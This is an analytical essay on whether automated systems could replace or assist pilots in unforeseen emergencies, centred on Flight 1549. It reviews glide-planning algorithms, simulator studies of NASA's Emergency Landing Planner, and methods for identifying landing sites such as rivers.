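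The study offers less evidence about unforeseen emergencies than its prominence in the debate suggests. It compared two pilots with one and did not test a machine in place of a crew. Cruise is also the most forgiving part of a flight. An airliner that loses both engines at 35,000 feet can glide for about twenty minutes, while Flight 1549 had three and a half. The most relevant finding is that automatic cross-checking works only for predictable decisions, so it will be least useful in an unpredictable emergency.

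### The case for the machine

Developers rarely claim in public that their systems could replace a captain. Matthew George, Merlin's chief executive, told CNN that his company is not "flipping a switch to uncrewed airplanes" and wants artificial intelligence (AI) to work alongside pilots. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) mentions more than a dozen firms working on cockpit products that involve AI, and describes three that are bringing it to general aviation (mostly private and small aircraft).

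Some writers make a bolder claim. The AVweb columnist who disagreed with Gregoire argued in 2020 that flying does not take exceptional intelligence, and that old-fashioned training and regulatory hurdles have made the skill look more mysterious than it is. In the columnist's view, machines can easily handle the hand-eye coordination and some of the analysis. Garmin's Autoland, for example, needs very little computing power. The columnist also argued that it does not matter whether a machine thinks like a person, as long as it reliably does what an intelligent pilot would do.

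This argument is strongest when the crew has little time. Much of the work in the first minute of an emergency like Flight 1549 is measurement and arithmetic. A computer can do the arithmetic in under a second, whereas Sullenberger took nearly a minute to decide that LaGuardia was out of reach. A sudden bang may also startle pilots into freezing for a few seconds, or into fixating on one instrument and missing the others, while a program continues at its usual speed.

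Programs do not get tired either. In August 2026 the European Cockpit Association surveyed nearly 7,200 pilots in 32 countries. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Над 75% от европейските пилоти са заспивали неволно по време на полет* that 76.8 per cent said they had fallen asleep for a moment while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, and about a quarter said it had happened five times or more. The true rates may be lower, because pilots were reporting on themselves to an association that campaigns for better rest rules. Both sides can use the survey, since even a much lower rate would be a problem for arguments that depend on rested pilots and a reason not to leave one pilot alone for two hours.

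As evidence that machines outperform pilots in combat, the AVweb columnist cites an August 2020 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an algorithm beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The algorithm had trained for exactly this kind of fight, and nothing unforeseen happened to its aircraft. The pilot, who had far less practice against such an opponent, survived longer as the fights went on. The contest is good evidence of the algorithm's speed and precision, but almost no evidence of how it would handle an emergency outside its training data.

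The columnist also praises machines for being more consistent than people. Consistency helps when the programmed response is right, but a wrong response is a fault in every aircraft with the same software, whereas a pilot's misjudgement usually endangers one flight. The columnist asks whether an AI pilot might have done better than the crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The example is awkward because faulty automatic commands to lower the nose set off both accidents.

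### What the 80 per cent figure counts

George told CNN that human error still causes 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and that reducing it would be a good use of his company's time. He gave no source, but the figure has circulated for many years. A 2007 article in Boeing's magazine *AERO* used it, counting errors by air traffic controllers and mechanics as well as pilots. Replacing the pilots would not remove those errors. According to the article, machines caused about 80 per cent of accidents in the early days of flight.

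That reversal does not mean that pilots have become worse. A high human share of accidents may partly reflect good engineering. Suppose that pilots' errors and equipment failures each cause 40 accidents a year, so the human share is half. If engineers then improve the equipment until it causes only 10, the human share rises to 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, although pilots make as many fatal mistakes as before.

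The figure also covers only flights that ended in an accident. It leaves out crews that deal with a failed engine and land safely, and nobody keeps a full count of such flights. Counting them could change the conclusion entirely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose birds, storms and broken parts endanger 1,000 flights a year, and crews save 990 of them and the other ten crash. The crews' own mistakes cause 40 more accidents on flights that were otherwise in good order. Human error then causes 80 per cent of the 50 accidents, although crews prevented 990 others.

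Now let a machine replace the crews. If it saves a fraction s of the endangered flights and causes m accidents through its own faults, then:

accidents per year = 1,000 × (1 − s) + m

A machine that never causes an accident itself (m = 0) matches the crews only if it saves 95 per cent of the endangered flights, since 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If it saves 90 per cent, there will be 100 accidents, twice as many as before, even though accidents from pilot error have disappeared. If its own faults cause 20 accidents a year, it has to save 97 per cent to match the crews. With these numbers, the machine can be somewhat worse at rescues than the crews, who save 99 per cent, and still have fewer accidents overall, because it avoids their mistakes on ordinary flights.

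The 80 per cent figure cannot settle the argument for either side. It does support automating the ordinary tasks in which people make avoidable mistakes. To justify removing the pilots, George would also need to know how many flights crews save and how many of those his system would have saved. The figure is also hard to apply to airliners, because "accidents in aviation" includes private flying, where pilots often have much less training and no co-pilot.

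### A machine that proposes and a pilot who decides

Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer then at the University of Michigan, designed an emergency planner that divides the work differently. In her 2010 conference paper, *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, she called Sullenberger's decisions wise but thought he should not have had to make them without hard data on which runways he could reach. She quoted the aviation writer William Langewiesche, who had made the same complaint. The A320's computers already held the aircraft's height, the wind, the terrain and the position of nearby runways. Langewiesche wrote that Airbus could easily have added the aircraft's gliding performance, but the system made no suggestion to the crew.

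In Atkins's scheme, the computer detects that the engines are producing no power even though the throttles are set for it. It then plans a glide to the best runway within reach and displays the path, along with how much height the aircraft would have to spare on arrival. It sends the same plan to air traffic control, so controllers can clear other aircraft from the path and need not suggest airports that the crew cannot reach. The plan remains a recommendation until the pilot accepts it, at which point the displayed path might turn from red to green.

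This arrangement suits the information that the pilot and the computer each have. Atkins's planner had a database of runways but no map of the terrain or the river, so it could not help further once it found no reachable runway. The captain would have had to think of the river himself. The computer could still have saved him time by displaying "no runway within range" in the first seconds, because he took most of a minute to establish that.

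Atkins's position on the pilot's consent is better described as a view about aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit than as a principle for all aircraft. She suggested in the same paper that an unmanned aircraft could use her method to land automatically if someone had identified safe landing places beforehand. A later version of her system also included a component for adjusting how much the automation does on its own.

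Stanford researcher Mykel Kochenderfer's position is less clear. He told CNN that developers are designing newer systems to handle a broader range of unexpected situations than older, rule-based automation could. He called the approach very promising for safety, but said the industry has a long way to go in making the technology robust and earning trust. His comments are compatible with leaving decisions to the pilot or with eventually giving more of them to a machine.

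A serious objection to the middle position is that a proposal made under time pressure may in practice be an order. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong raises the general problem that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without having the time, information or technical means to control it. In Atkins's reconstruction of Flight 1549, the last runway passed out of reach about sixteen seconds after the bird strike. A captain who receives a proposal during those seconds cannot repeat the calculation. He can look out of the window and judge whether the path seems plausible, but every second this takes makes the path less likely to work. Refusing is also a personal risk because if the aircraft then crashes, investigators will find that he rejected a computed route to a runway.

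An incomplete list from the planner creates another danger. A highlighted path to LaGuardia might keep a captain from considering the river. If the planner had overestimated the glide, the captain would discover the error over Manhattan, with no good place left to land.

The design can reduce these problems but not remove them. Showing the spare height lets the captain quickly see a reason to refuse a plan. He may trust one that leaves 800 feet to spare and distrust one that leaves 50. Pilots may also have information the planner lacks, such as a strange vibration in the wing. Researchers could test whether crews would challenge the display by giving them a faulty proposal in a simulator, varying the time available, and counting how often they catch the fault.

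Pilots already take orders from the collision-avoidance system, and the plan for one pilot in cruise assumed that the aircraft would fly the avoiding manoeuvre automatically while the pilot only monitored it. Yi's article recommends that regulators openly decide how much authority machines should have over each type of decision. Machines would make some decisions alone, need confirmation for others, and in certain emergencies act first, with people reviewing the decision later. This seems more honest than calling the pilot the decision-maker in every case. But it requires regulators to sort emergencies into types beforehand, and the pilots' associations doubt that anyone can do that.

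### Where they disagree

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that a computer can calculate a glide faster than a pilot, and hardly anyone expects airlines to carry passengers without a pilot soon. Much of the public argument is about crew numbers, costs and trust. The disagreement about new emergencies is narrower and depends on a few questions that evidence can help answer.

One disagreement is over whether a machine can find an option that nobody listed for it. Defenders of pilots regard this as a human ability and cite the landing on the Hudson River. A developer can reply that a search of a good map, using a general definition of a landing place, would have included the river without anyone naming it. Much then depends on whether such a search can find the good places without also returning many where a landing would kill everyone aboard.

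They also disagree about how many situations a system must handle. If every combination of failure, weather and place counts as a separate case, designers can never cover them all. But bird strikes, empty tanks and volcanic ash can all leave an airliner gliding without thrust, and choosing where to land may then be much the same problem. A system that responds to effects rather than causes may therefore have far fewer cases to cover.

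Developers disagree with their critics more than with pilots about whether automated systems can handle situations outside their training. Merlin expects data from its flights to improve its system, and Kochenderfer describes systems meant to handle unexpected situations. Neither claim establishes how a learned controller behaves when an aircraft is damaged in a way its training didn't include. That may depend on whether the damage changes the aircraft's response gradually or abruptly.

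Finally, the two sides have different pilots in mind. Pilots' associations describe well-trained, rested crews and cite famous rescues, while their opponents cite errors and crashes. When Sullenberger landed on the Hudson, he had nearly 20,000 flying hours, good visibility and a calm river. Passengers get whichever crew is on duty, so a fair test would compare automated systems with the full range of working pilots, in emergencies that neither had trained for.

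## How a computer plans a glide after the engines fail

After an airliner loses its engines, a planner mostly has to solve a geometry problem. The aircraft trades height for distance at a fairly predictable rate, and it covers less distance for the same loss of height when it turns. The basic method is old. Atkins reconstructed Flight 1549 in 2010 with software her group had written in 2004 and 2005, changing only the figures for the A320's glide.

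### From a footprint to a flight path

The program first estimates the landing footprint, the area of ground the aircraft can reach in a glide. It uses the aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, and the wind, to trace the best possible glide to the ground in each of the main directions. The footprint extends less far behind the aircraft, because gliding there requires a turn, and wind shifts the whole area downwind. An A320 gliding at 225 knots with a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1 sinks at about 13 knots. In the 13.4-knot wind that Atkins took from Flight 1549's recorder, it would cover 16.2 feet of ground for each foot of height into the wind, and 18.3 feet with the wind behind it.

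The program then searches a database of American runways for those inside the footprint that are long and wide enough for the aircraft and have suitable weather. If it finds none, it loosens the requirements and tries again. If it still finds none, it reports that the aircraft must land somewhere other than a runway.

Next it gives each remaining runway a score:

score = 0.15 × (length + width + instrument approach + distance inside the footprint) + 0.1 × (headwind + crosswind + surface + repair facilities)

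Each term runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value is better, so a runway with no crosswind gets a 1 for crosswind. Atkins chose the weights herself and expected experts to set the final ones. At LaGuardia all the runways were 7,000 feet long and 150 feet wide, so only the wind separated them. Runway 31 came first with 0.99, followed by runway 13 with 0.90, runway 4 with 0.86 and runway 22 with 0.84. (A runway's number is its compass direction in tens of degrees, so an aircraft landing on runway 31 is heading north-west, which that day was almost straight into the wind.)

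The program now draws a route to the top-ranked runway using a Dubins path, which is the shortest route between two positions and headings for a vehicle that can only move forward and has a minimum turning radius. The mathematician Lester Dubins worked out these paths in 1957. When the two positions are reasonably far apart, the shortest route is a turn, a straight line and another turn. Each turn can go left or right, so the program measures all four combinations and keeps the shortest.

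Finally, the program subtracts the height the aircraft will lose along the route. If the aircraft would arrive too high, the program lengthens the final approach or adds an S-shaped turn to lose the extra height. If it would arrive too low, the program moves on to the next runway. Another route to the same runway wouldn't help, because the Dubins path is already the shortest at that turn radius.

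### What a turn costs

Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, reduce an aircraft's gliding performance to two formulas:

g = g₀ cos φ

r = v² / (G tan φ)

Here φ is the bank angle, g₀ is the glide ratio in straight flight and g is the glide ratio in the turn. The radius of the turn is r, in feet, and v is the airspeed in knots. G is the acceleration due to gravity, which is 11.29 in these units. The first formula holds because a banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, so less of the lift supports the aircraft's weight while the drag stays the same. The second formula gives a tighter turn for a steeper bank or a lower speed.

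The table applies the formulas to an A320 gliding at 225 knots with a straight-line glide ratio of 17.25 to 1. The glide ratios and radii come from Paul and colleagues. The height lost in a half-turn is the length of the turn, π times the radius, divided by the glide ratio.

| Bank angle | Glide ratio | Radius of turn | Length of a half-turn | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 16.21 to 1 | 12,319 ft | 38,700 ft | 2,390 ft |
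| 30° | 14.92 to 1 | 7,766 ft | 24,400 ft | 1,640 ft |
| 45° | 12.19 to 1 | 4,484 ft | 14,090 ft | 1,160 ft |

Flight 1549 had roughly 3,000 feet of altitude to lose. Suppose an A320 at that height has to make a half-turn, fly straight, and then make a quarter-turn to line up with a runway. At 45 degrees of bank, the two turns use about 1,730 feet, and the remaining 1,270 feet is enough for 3.6 nautical miles of straight flight. At 30 degrees, the turns use about 2,450 feet, which leaves enough for only 1.6 nautical miles. A pilot who turns gently, as pilots normally do with passengers aboard, may therefore fail to reach a runway that was within range with steeper turns.

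Combining the two formulas gives the height lost in a half-turn as πv² / (G g₀ sin φ), which at a given speed decreases as the bank gets steeper. But a steeper bank also brings the aircraft closer to a stall, because the stalling speed rises with the square root of 1/cos φ. *Altitude-Loss Optimal Glides in Engine Failure Emergencies* (Segal, Bar-Gill and Shimkin, 2023) includes this relation in its glide planner. The stalling speed is 19 per cent higher at 45 degrees than in level flight, and 41 per cent higher at 60 degrees. If the pilot adds speed in the same proportion to keep a safe margin, the height lost varies with 1/(sin φ cos φ), which is smallest at 45 degrees.

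A steep turn is also risky close to the ground, so Paul and colleagues score whole paths rather than runways. Their program tries banks of 20, 30 and 45 degrees and averages six measures for each path: average height, average distance from the runway, steepness of the banks in relation to height, number of turns, total length, and length of the final straight. It scales each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. A high score therefore only means that a path is better than the other candidates, and a path that barely reaches the runway can still score well.

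The program allows some margin at the end of the flight. It plans the last straight segment at a glide ratio of only 9 to 1, as if the flaps and landing gear were already down. A crew that arrives a little low can delay lowering them and still reach the runway.

### Two reconstructions of Flight 1549

Atkins gave her program Flight 1549's recorded positions at four-second intervals to find when the last runway went out of reach. She assumed a glide at 160 knots, turns at 35 degrees of bank, a steady wind, and a glide ratio of about 15 to 1, or 2.5 nautical miles for each 1,000 feet of height lost. The program found a path to a runway from the positions at 4, 8 and 12 seconds on her clock, but not from the position at 16. It took less than a second to run on an ordinary single-core PC.

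Paul and colleagues repeated the exercise with a glide at 225 knots and no wind. With a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, their program could still find a glide to a runway 28 seconds into the emergency. With a ratio of 19 to 1, which they calculated from simulator data, it could do so up to 36 seconds in. They suggest the higher ratio may be realistic because the left engine was still turning and may have produced a little thrust.

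These results are closer than they look, because they are timed from different moments. Paul and colleagues count from the captain's word "birds", while Atkins counts from the aircraft's highest point, about 16 seconds later. Her last successful position, at 12 seconds, has the same latitude and longitude as theirs at 28 seconds. Her paper gives the limit for reaching a runway as about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but in her own data a runway was still within reach about 11 seconds later. The table times both sets of results from the same moment.

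| Seconds after "birds" | Runway chosen by Atkins's program | Reachable at 17.25 to 1, Paul and colleagues | Reachable at 19 to 1, Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 24 | 13 | 13, 22 | 13, 22 |
| 28 | 22 | 13 | 13, 22 |
| 32 | none | none | 13, 22 |
| 36 | not run | not reported | 13 |
| 40 | not run | not reported | none |

Twenty-three seconds after the call of "birds", Sullenberger announced that he was turning back to LaGuardia. If the reconstructions are right, a return was still feasible then, but only for about another five to thirteen seconds. He ruled out LaGuardia at 60 seconds, by which time neither program would have found a feasible glide path there.

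The two programs give closer answers on the time limit than on the runway. At 28 seconds, Atkins's program calculates that the plane can reach runway 22 but not runway 13. With Paul and colleagues' lower glide ratio, their program calculates the reverse. Different assumptions about speed, bank, wind and height probably explain the disagreement. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, so a captain who had received either recommendation at that moment would have had good reason to doubt it.

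They disagree about height, among other things. At that shared position, Atkins puts the aircraft at 2,789 feet, while Paul and colleagues put it at 3,024. Paul and colleagues use a "true altitude" 264 feet above the flight recorder's reading, and Atkins's figures stay close to that reading. The 235-foot difference is about the height the aircraft lost in the next five seconds, so it is large compared with the margins in dispute.

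Atkins assumed a gliding speed of 160 knots, while Sullenberger was aiming for about 223. Atkins considers her figure cautious, because slowing down from 200 knots would have gained some height that her calculation leaves out. But a slower aircraft turns much more tightly. With her glide ratio and bank angle, an aircraft loses about 820 feet in a half-turn at 160 knots and 1,590 feet at 223. At the higher speed, her program might well have stopped finding reachable runways sooner.

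The program's scoring causes a different problem, because it can rank a runway that is almost out of reach above a safer one. At 20 seconds the program recommended runway 31 because of its headwind. Four seconds later the plane could no longer reach runway 31, but it could reach runway 13 easily enough to add a mile of straight approach. A captain who spent those four seconds considering the first recommendation would have accepted a path that no longer worked. The score includes how far inside the footprint a runway lies, but that distance differs little between runways at the same airport, where the difficulty comes from the turns needed to line up.

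Paul and colleagues also report two positions that don't match where the aircraft was at the stated times. The latitude for 36 seconds would put it south of LaGuardia, miles from its actual position. A digit is probably missing, but the error makes the result at 36 seconds less certain than the one at 32. For the failed attempt at 32 seconds with the lower glide ratio, they give the position the aircraft reached at 40 seconds, so the true limit in that case could be a little later than 28 seconds.

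Their program also found no path to Teterboro, although the researchers had landed there themselves in simulator trials. The program accepts only routes made of a curve, a straight line and another curve, with the same radius for every turn, whereas a pilot can vary the bank along the way. When a planner finds no path, a landing may therefore still be possible using manoeuvres outside its small set.

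### Measuring the glide in flight

Both reconstructions start from an assumed glide ratio, which damage could make badly wrong. Paul and colleagues deal with this by having the computer measure the ratio as the aircraft descends. Every second, the program divides the distance flown over the last few seconds by the height lost. It waits for a stable period, which means ten seconds of continuous descent in which the measured ratios do not vary too much, and takes their average. It then converts this into the equivalent ratio for straight flight:

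g₀ = measured ratio / (δ cos φ)

The factor δ allows for the extra drag of flaps or landing gear, and is 1 when both are retracted. Suppose an aircraft banked at 30 degrees with both retracted travels 10.4 feet for each foot it descends. Dividing by cos 30°, or 0.866, gives a straight-line glide ratio of 12 to 1. If the planner had been using 17.25, it now redraws the footprint and recalculates every path. At the new ratio, the aircraft loses 1,660 feet in a half-turn banked at 45 degrees, instead of 1,160.

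The program uses the measured glide ratio, so it doesn't have to identify the damage. Torn metal, ice or an open door would all lower that ratio, and so could kinds of damage that no engineer had thought of. This counters the claim that designers must foresee every failure, but only for failures whose main effect is a worse glide. If the damage stopped the aircraft from turning left or made it hard to control, the measured ratio could look normal even though the aircraft couldn't fly the planned path.

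The method also needs ten seconds of continuous descent, and Flight 1549 had very little time. The aircraft was climbing until 16 seconds after "birds", so the method could not have had the data it needed before the 26-second mark. At a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, the last successful path started at the 28-second mark.

Even then the measurement would have been misleading. According to the recorder data that Paul and colleagues reproduce, the aircraft lost 548 feet between 24 and 36 seconds and covered about 3,850 feet through the air, a ratio of only 7 to 1. It was turning, but also speeding up from 185 to 199 knots, and the added speed accounts for roughly 230 of the 548 feet. The aircraft could still have used the energy stored in that speed to glide further. The formula assumes the aircraft is already at its best glide speed, so it would have attributed all of the lost height to drag,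 and the planner would have calculated that every runway was out of reach.

Engineers could correct this by measuring the loss of total energy, which combines height and speed. After a failure at cruising height, ten seconds of measurement is a short delay, and the crew would have time to settle at the right speed. Live measurement therefore seems most useful in long glides.

### What the reconstructions leave out

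In both studies, the aircraft begins the correct turn at the same position where the program starts its calculation. A real system would first have to detect the loss of thrust and treat it as permanent, and any time a pilot took to approve the plan would delay the turn further. Atkins starts her clock at the top of the climb, which leaves 16 seconds for these steps before her first measured delay. Paul and colleagues start theirs at "birds", so their earliest cases assume an almost instant reaction.

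Neither study models gusts or imperfect flying. Paul and colleagues checked some of their paths by flying them in an A320 simulator, which shows that the paths can be flown but not how often a pilot would succeed. The investigators' simulator pilots turned back at once but reached a runway in only 8 of 15 attempts. An automated pilot would probably hold speed and bank more accurately than they did, but nobody has measured by how much in this situation.

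Small errors matter because they add up over the whole path. On a straight glide of six nautical miles, a glide ratio 5 per cent lower than planned brings the aircraft down about 1,800 feet short. A glide ratio higher than planned is much less serious, since an aircraft that is too high can lower its flaps early or add an S-turn. If the planner aims for the average case and leaves no height to spare, the aircraft will land short about half the time.

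In New York, falling short would have meant hitting buildings, the danger that most concerned Sullenberger. Atkins's score for a runway was the same whether the approach crossed water or housing. To account for this danger, a program would need to estimate the chance of arriving and the harm from falling short, not just whether the runway is reachable. Paul and colleagues leave the chance of arriving to future work. They also leave out landing places other than runways, although they name the Hudson as an obvious one.

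"Reachable up to 28 seconds" is therefore best read as an upper limit. A computer that flew the aircraft itself might have come close to that limit on a calm day with an accurate model. But Atkins's claim that her planner could have enabled a safe return to LaGuardia is about geometry, and there is much weaker evidence that trying to return would have been the right decision.

### Planners since 2023

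Recent planners fill some of these gaps. The one by Segal and colleagues accounts for terrain. With no obstacles and a constant wind, the glide that loses the least height is a straight line at constant speed, flown faster into a headwind and slower with a tailwind. They show that when hills are in the way, the best route, ignoring height lost in turns, is a series of straight segments that touch the edges of the obstacles. The program needs to consider at most two points of contact per obstacle, which keeps the search short, and it can then add an estimate of the height lost in turns. They applied the method to a model of a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft, and carried out an initial flight experiment in a real one.

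In *Gradient-Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2025) tested a planner that steers away from densely populated areas where it can, using random emergencies over Long Island. The planner builds a path from many short segments instead of drawing one curve. At each step, it extends whichever partial path looks most promising based on slope, remaining distance and the population below.

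In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (February 2026), Tekaslan and Atkins extended the planner to avoid other air traffic. They divided the sky around Washington, D.C. into 9,000 blocks and counted how much traffic had passed through each on 29 January 2025, the day an airliner and an army helicopter collided there. They added helicopter routes and no-fly zones, and had the planner minimise the time a gliding aircraft spends in busy blocks. The planner also scores runways differently from Atkins's 2010 program, giving half the weight to the aircraft's height relative to its distance from the runway. This should make it less likely to recommend a runway that is barely in reach.

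They tested the planner on two sets of 1,000 simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182, another small single-engine aircraft. In the first set, the planner accounted only for air traffic and failed to find a path in 18 cases. In the second, it also accounted for people on the ground and failed in 30. A simple Dubins planner, used as both the comparison and the backup, failed in only seven cases in each set. In the first set, at least one of the two planners always found a path.

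These are high rates, but Tekaslan and Atkins selected only starting points from which the aircraft could reach a runway, and assumed that the wind was steady and known. The percentages therefore measure how often the program finds a path when one exists, and are little evidence of how many real emergencies it would resolve. The failures were concentrated near the limits of the aircraft's reach. Flight 1549 was near those limits within seconds, so the older, simpler method might have served it better.

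Where both methods worked, the new planner usually kept the aircraft further from other traffic. In the first set, exposure to traffic differed noticeably between the two methods in 716 cases, and it was lower with the new planner in 621 of them. In one case, the aircraft's engine failed at 8,309 feet, about five miles west of the capital's main airport. The Dubins path ran through departing traffic, with exposure equivalent to 80 seconds in the busiest airspace. The new planner's path circled in a gap between the traffic streams to lose height.

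The planner's drawback is its computing time. It took 2.9 seconds on average when it found a path to its first-choice runway, and nearly 28 in the slowest case. When it also had to try other runways, the average rose to 15.7 seconds. Tekaslan and Atkins point out that 2.9 seconds compares well with the time a pilot may lose to sudden shock, which can impair decisions for up to 10 seconds. They set a limit of three seconds, about the time a Cessna 182 needs to settle into a glide, and within it the planner beat the Dubins method in 62 per cent of cases. When the comparison included people on the ground, the share fell to 36 per cent. It would make sense to show the simple Dubins path at once and replace it if the search found something better.

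An aircraft flying such a path in wind must control its speed, and without an engine it can do so only by raising or lowering its nose. *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026) describes how to calculate in advance, for each turn and each steady wind, a descent angle that keeps the speed within safe limits. The route planner then chooses only from manoeuvres calculated this way. The February planner uses a table of such manoeuvres. When 200 of its cases were simulated in more detail, the airspeed stayed within the acceptable margin, ranging from 87 to 97 knots in a light wind and from 82 to 100 knots in a 15-knot wind.

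By August 2026 the planner could also take moving aircraft into account. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) simulated more than 900 forced landings among recorded Washington air traffic. The gliding aircraft kept a safe distance from all others in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50.4 per cent for Dubins paths. For the remaining conflicts, a second program instructed the other aircraft to wait on the ground, change speed, change height, take a longer route or divert. It found workable instructions for all 575 conflicts, and the whole process took at most 5.7 seconds, including one second for radio messages. This assumes that every other aircraft receives its instruction and follows it. Tekaslan and colleagues decided against a learned controller because it would need training on a very broad range of encounters and would be hard to certify.

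All of these Washington tests used a small aircraft in distress, which makes the problem easier because small aircraft lose less height in turns. By the formulas given earlier, a Cessna 172 loses about 260 feet in a half-turn at 30 degrees of bank, while an A320 loses 1,640. At 3,000 feet, a light aircraft has enough height to change course several times, but an airliner may have enough for only one turn. Good results with a Cessna therefore do not carry over directly to airliners.

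The route planners also stop before the touchdown, where Flight 1549 had the most trouble. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) examines the last 40 metres of a descent without engines, using a model based on the DC-9 airliner. The method counts a touchdown as safe if the vertical speed is no more than 0.91 metres per second. It works backwards from these touchdowns to find the combinations of height, speed and descent angle from which the aircraft can still land safely, even with the worst disturbance in the model. From above about 22 metres, a safe landing was possible only if the aircraft temporarily exceeded a limit that the method treats as flexible.

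A follow-up, *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026), applies the same touchdown limit to the last 36 metres. It explains that such flexibility helps because an aircraft that briefly leaves its normal operating range may keep enough control to land safely. Flight 1549 hit the water at about four times these studies' touchdown limit.

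## How a computer could come to choose a river

Atkins's 2010 planner had only runways in its database. When none of them is within reach, Atkins writes, "no assistance is available".

A better search of that list would not have found the Hudson, because someone has to add rivers as a kind of option first. Engineers could do this in advance by putting water on the map. They could instead build a vision system that accepts any surface with the right properties, or rely on a general reasoning system to infer that water meets the requirements for a landing. These approaches leave very different amounts of the improvising to the machine.

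### Searching a list of runways

Most planners still choose a landing site from a list. The one that Tekaslan and Atkins tested over Washington in 2026 ranks six airports but not the Potomac, which flows right past one of them.

Ranking a list can still be very useful, and the best evidence comes from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. In *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues describe a program for damaged airliners, which may still have working engines. It scatters 1,000 points through the surrounding airspace, links each to its 100 nearest neighbours, and searches the links for the safest route to every runway in range. It produces a ranked list in under six seconds. In *Demonstration of the Emergency Landing Planner*, Kurklu, Meuleau and colleagues explain that a route's score is the product of its legs' chances of success. A route whose three legs have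 chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.68.

In 2010 the team installed the planner in a full-motion simulator and hired five crews of airline pilots for two days each. Each crew flew 16 runs, drawn from 36 combinations of place, flight plan, weather and damage. A few minutes into the cruise, the simulator introduced damage to the tail or left wing, and the crew had to pick a runway and land. Crews had the full planner on some runs, and on others either a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length or a ranked list without routes.

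In mild weather, crews did just as well with the plain list as with the planner, because a large nearby airport was usually the right choice. In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few of the hardest cases, they took four or five minutes with the planner and more than 20 with the plain list.

The planner ranked a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs low because visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong crosswind. Several crews chose it anyway, and almost all of them crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it mostly landed safely. So professional pilots can choose badly even when all the options are on the screen, and a computer can help by ranking those options, without adding new ones.

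The evidence is thin, though. Five crews is a small sample, the pilots came to know the scenarios, and some seemed tired by the second afternoon. Meuleau and colleagues themselves call many of the results anecdotal. The pilots also noticed how rough the ground was around the approach, which the planner ignored. And the team gave the planner the damaged aircraft's limits, which a real system would have to discover in flight.

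Every option in these tests was a recognised runway. Meuleau and colleagues saw "no fundamental reason" to leave out fields, highways and waterways, but thought a planner should probably consider them only if the airport options had run out or were too risky.

### Putting water on the map

Adding a river to such a planner would not be hard. An engineer could mark each straight stretch of water that is long and wide enough, give it a heading and two ends as if it were a runway, and attach an estimate of the chance of surviving a landing there. The existing search would then handle these stretches the same way it handles runways.

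Building a good map of unofficial landing places is harder, as Klos, Rosenbaum and Schiffmann found when they looked for them on dry land in *Ensemble Transfer Learning for Emergency Landing Field Identification* (2020). They used aerial photographs and height measurements covering about 248 square kilometres around Arnsberg, in western Germany, and trained neural networks on small square patches that they had labelled by hand as landable or not. A second program looked for strips of landable ground at least 33 metres wide and long enough for a two-seat training aircraft, allowing for slope.

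The networks classified more than 99.9 per cent of the test patches correctly, but when the researchers applied them to the whole area, the networks marked a ditch between two fields as landable. The researchers had to label more ditches and fences by hand and train another network to correct the error. A single bad patch can wreck a landing, so it matters how often a network catches hazards such as ditches. The test patches may contain few ditches, in which case a network could miss many of them and still classify 99.9 per cent of all patches correctly.

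The final database held 54,997 landing strips, but they overlap heavily because the program tried the same ground at many angles and offsets. Even if every strip were the size of the smallest, their combined area would be about ten times the area that the networks had marked as landable. Only 11,960 were long enough to meet the European regulator's recommended margin for very short, wet grass. Klos and colleagues also did not check the approaches, so a strip might lie behind a row of trees.

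The longest strip was 894 metres, less than half the length of LaGuardia's runways. A similar map would therefore be of very little use to an airliner, at least in country like this. A wide river is one of the few surfaces near a city long enough for a large aircraft, so water matters more to an airliner's planner than to a light aircraft's.

Klos and colleagues mention Flight 1549's landing on the Hudson in their opening paragraph, yet they treat water as a hazard and criticize earlier methods for not excluding it. That is sensible for a two-seater surrounded by fields, but it also shows that a designer can know about the Hudson landing and still not include rivers among the possible landing sites.

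If engineers included rivers in the computer's list of possible landing sites, they would have done all the improvising, and the computer would only look up the result. Passengers would have no reason to mind, but the computer could choose only the kinds of surface the engineers had thought of.

### Recognising a surface from above

The designer of a vision system specifies properties, and the machine finds places that have them. An early example is SafeUAV, a drone program that labels each part of a camera image as horizontal, vertical or something else, and treats horizontal areas as landable. Klos and colleagues object that it therefore accepts highways and water. This is plainly a fault in a drone. On Flight 1549 it would have correctly accepted the river, but for a poor reason, because an aircraft won't necessarily float on a flat surface, nor will people necessarily be able to get out.

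Designers have mostly dealt with the problem by teaching their systems to recognise water and reject it. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists water among the things that learned landing systems usually reject, along with people, vehicles and vegetation. The paper's own system, also for drones, identifies surfaces and judges their safety in separate steps. A small neural network divides the camera image into regions such as grass, paving, roof or water. The system then uses ordinary geometry to estimate each region's size, flatness and distance from other objects. Finally, it applies fixed logical rules to decide which regions are safe, and rejects any region it classifies as hazardous in even one of several successive frames.

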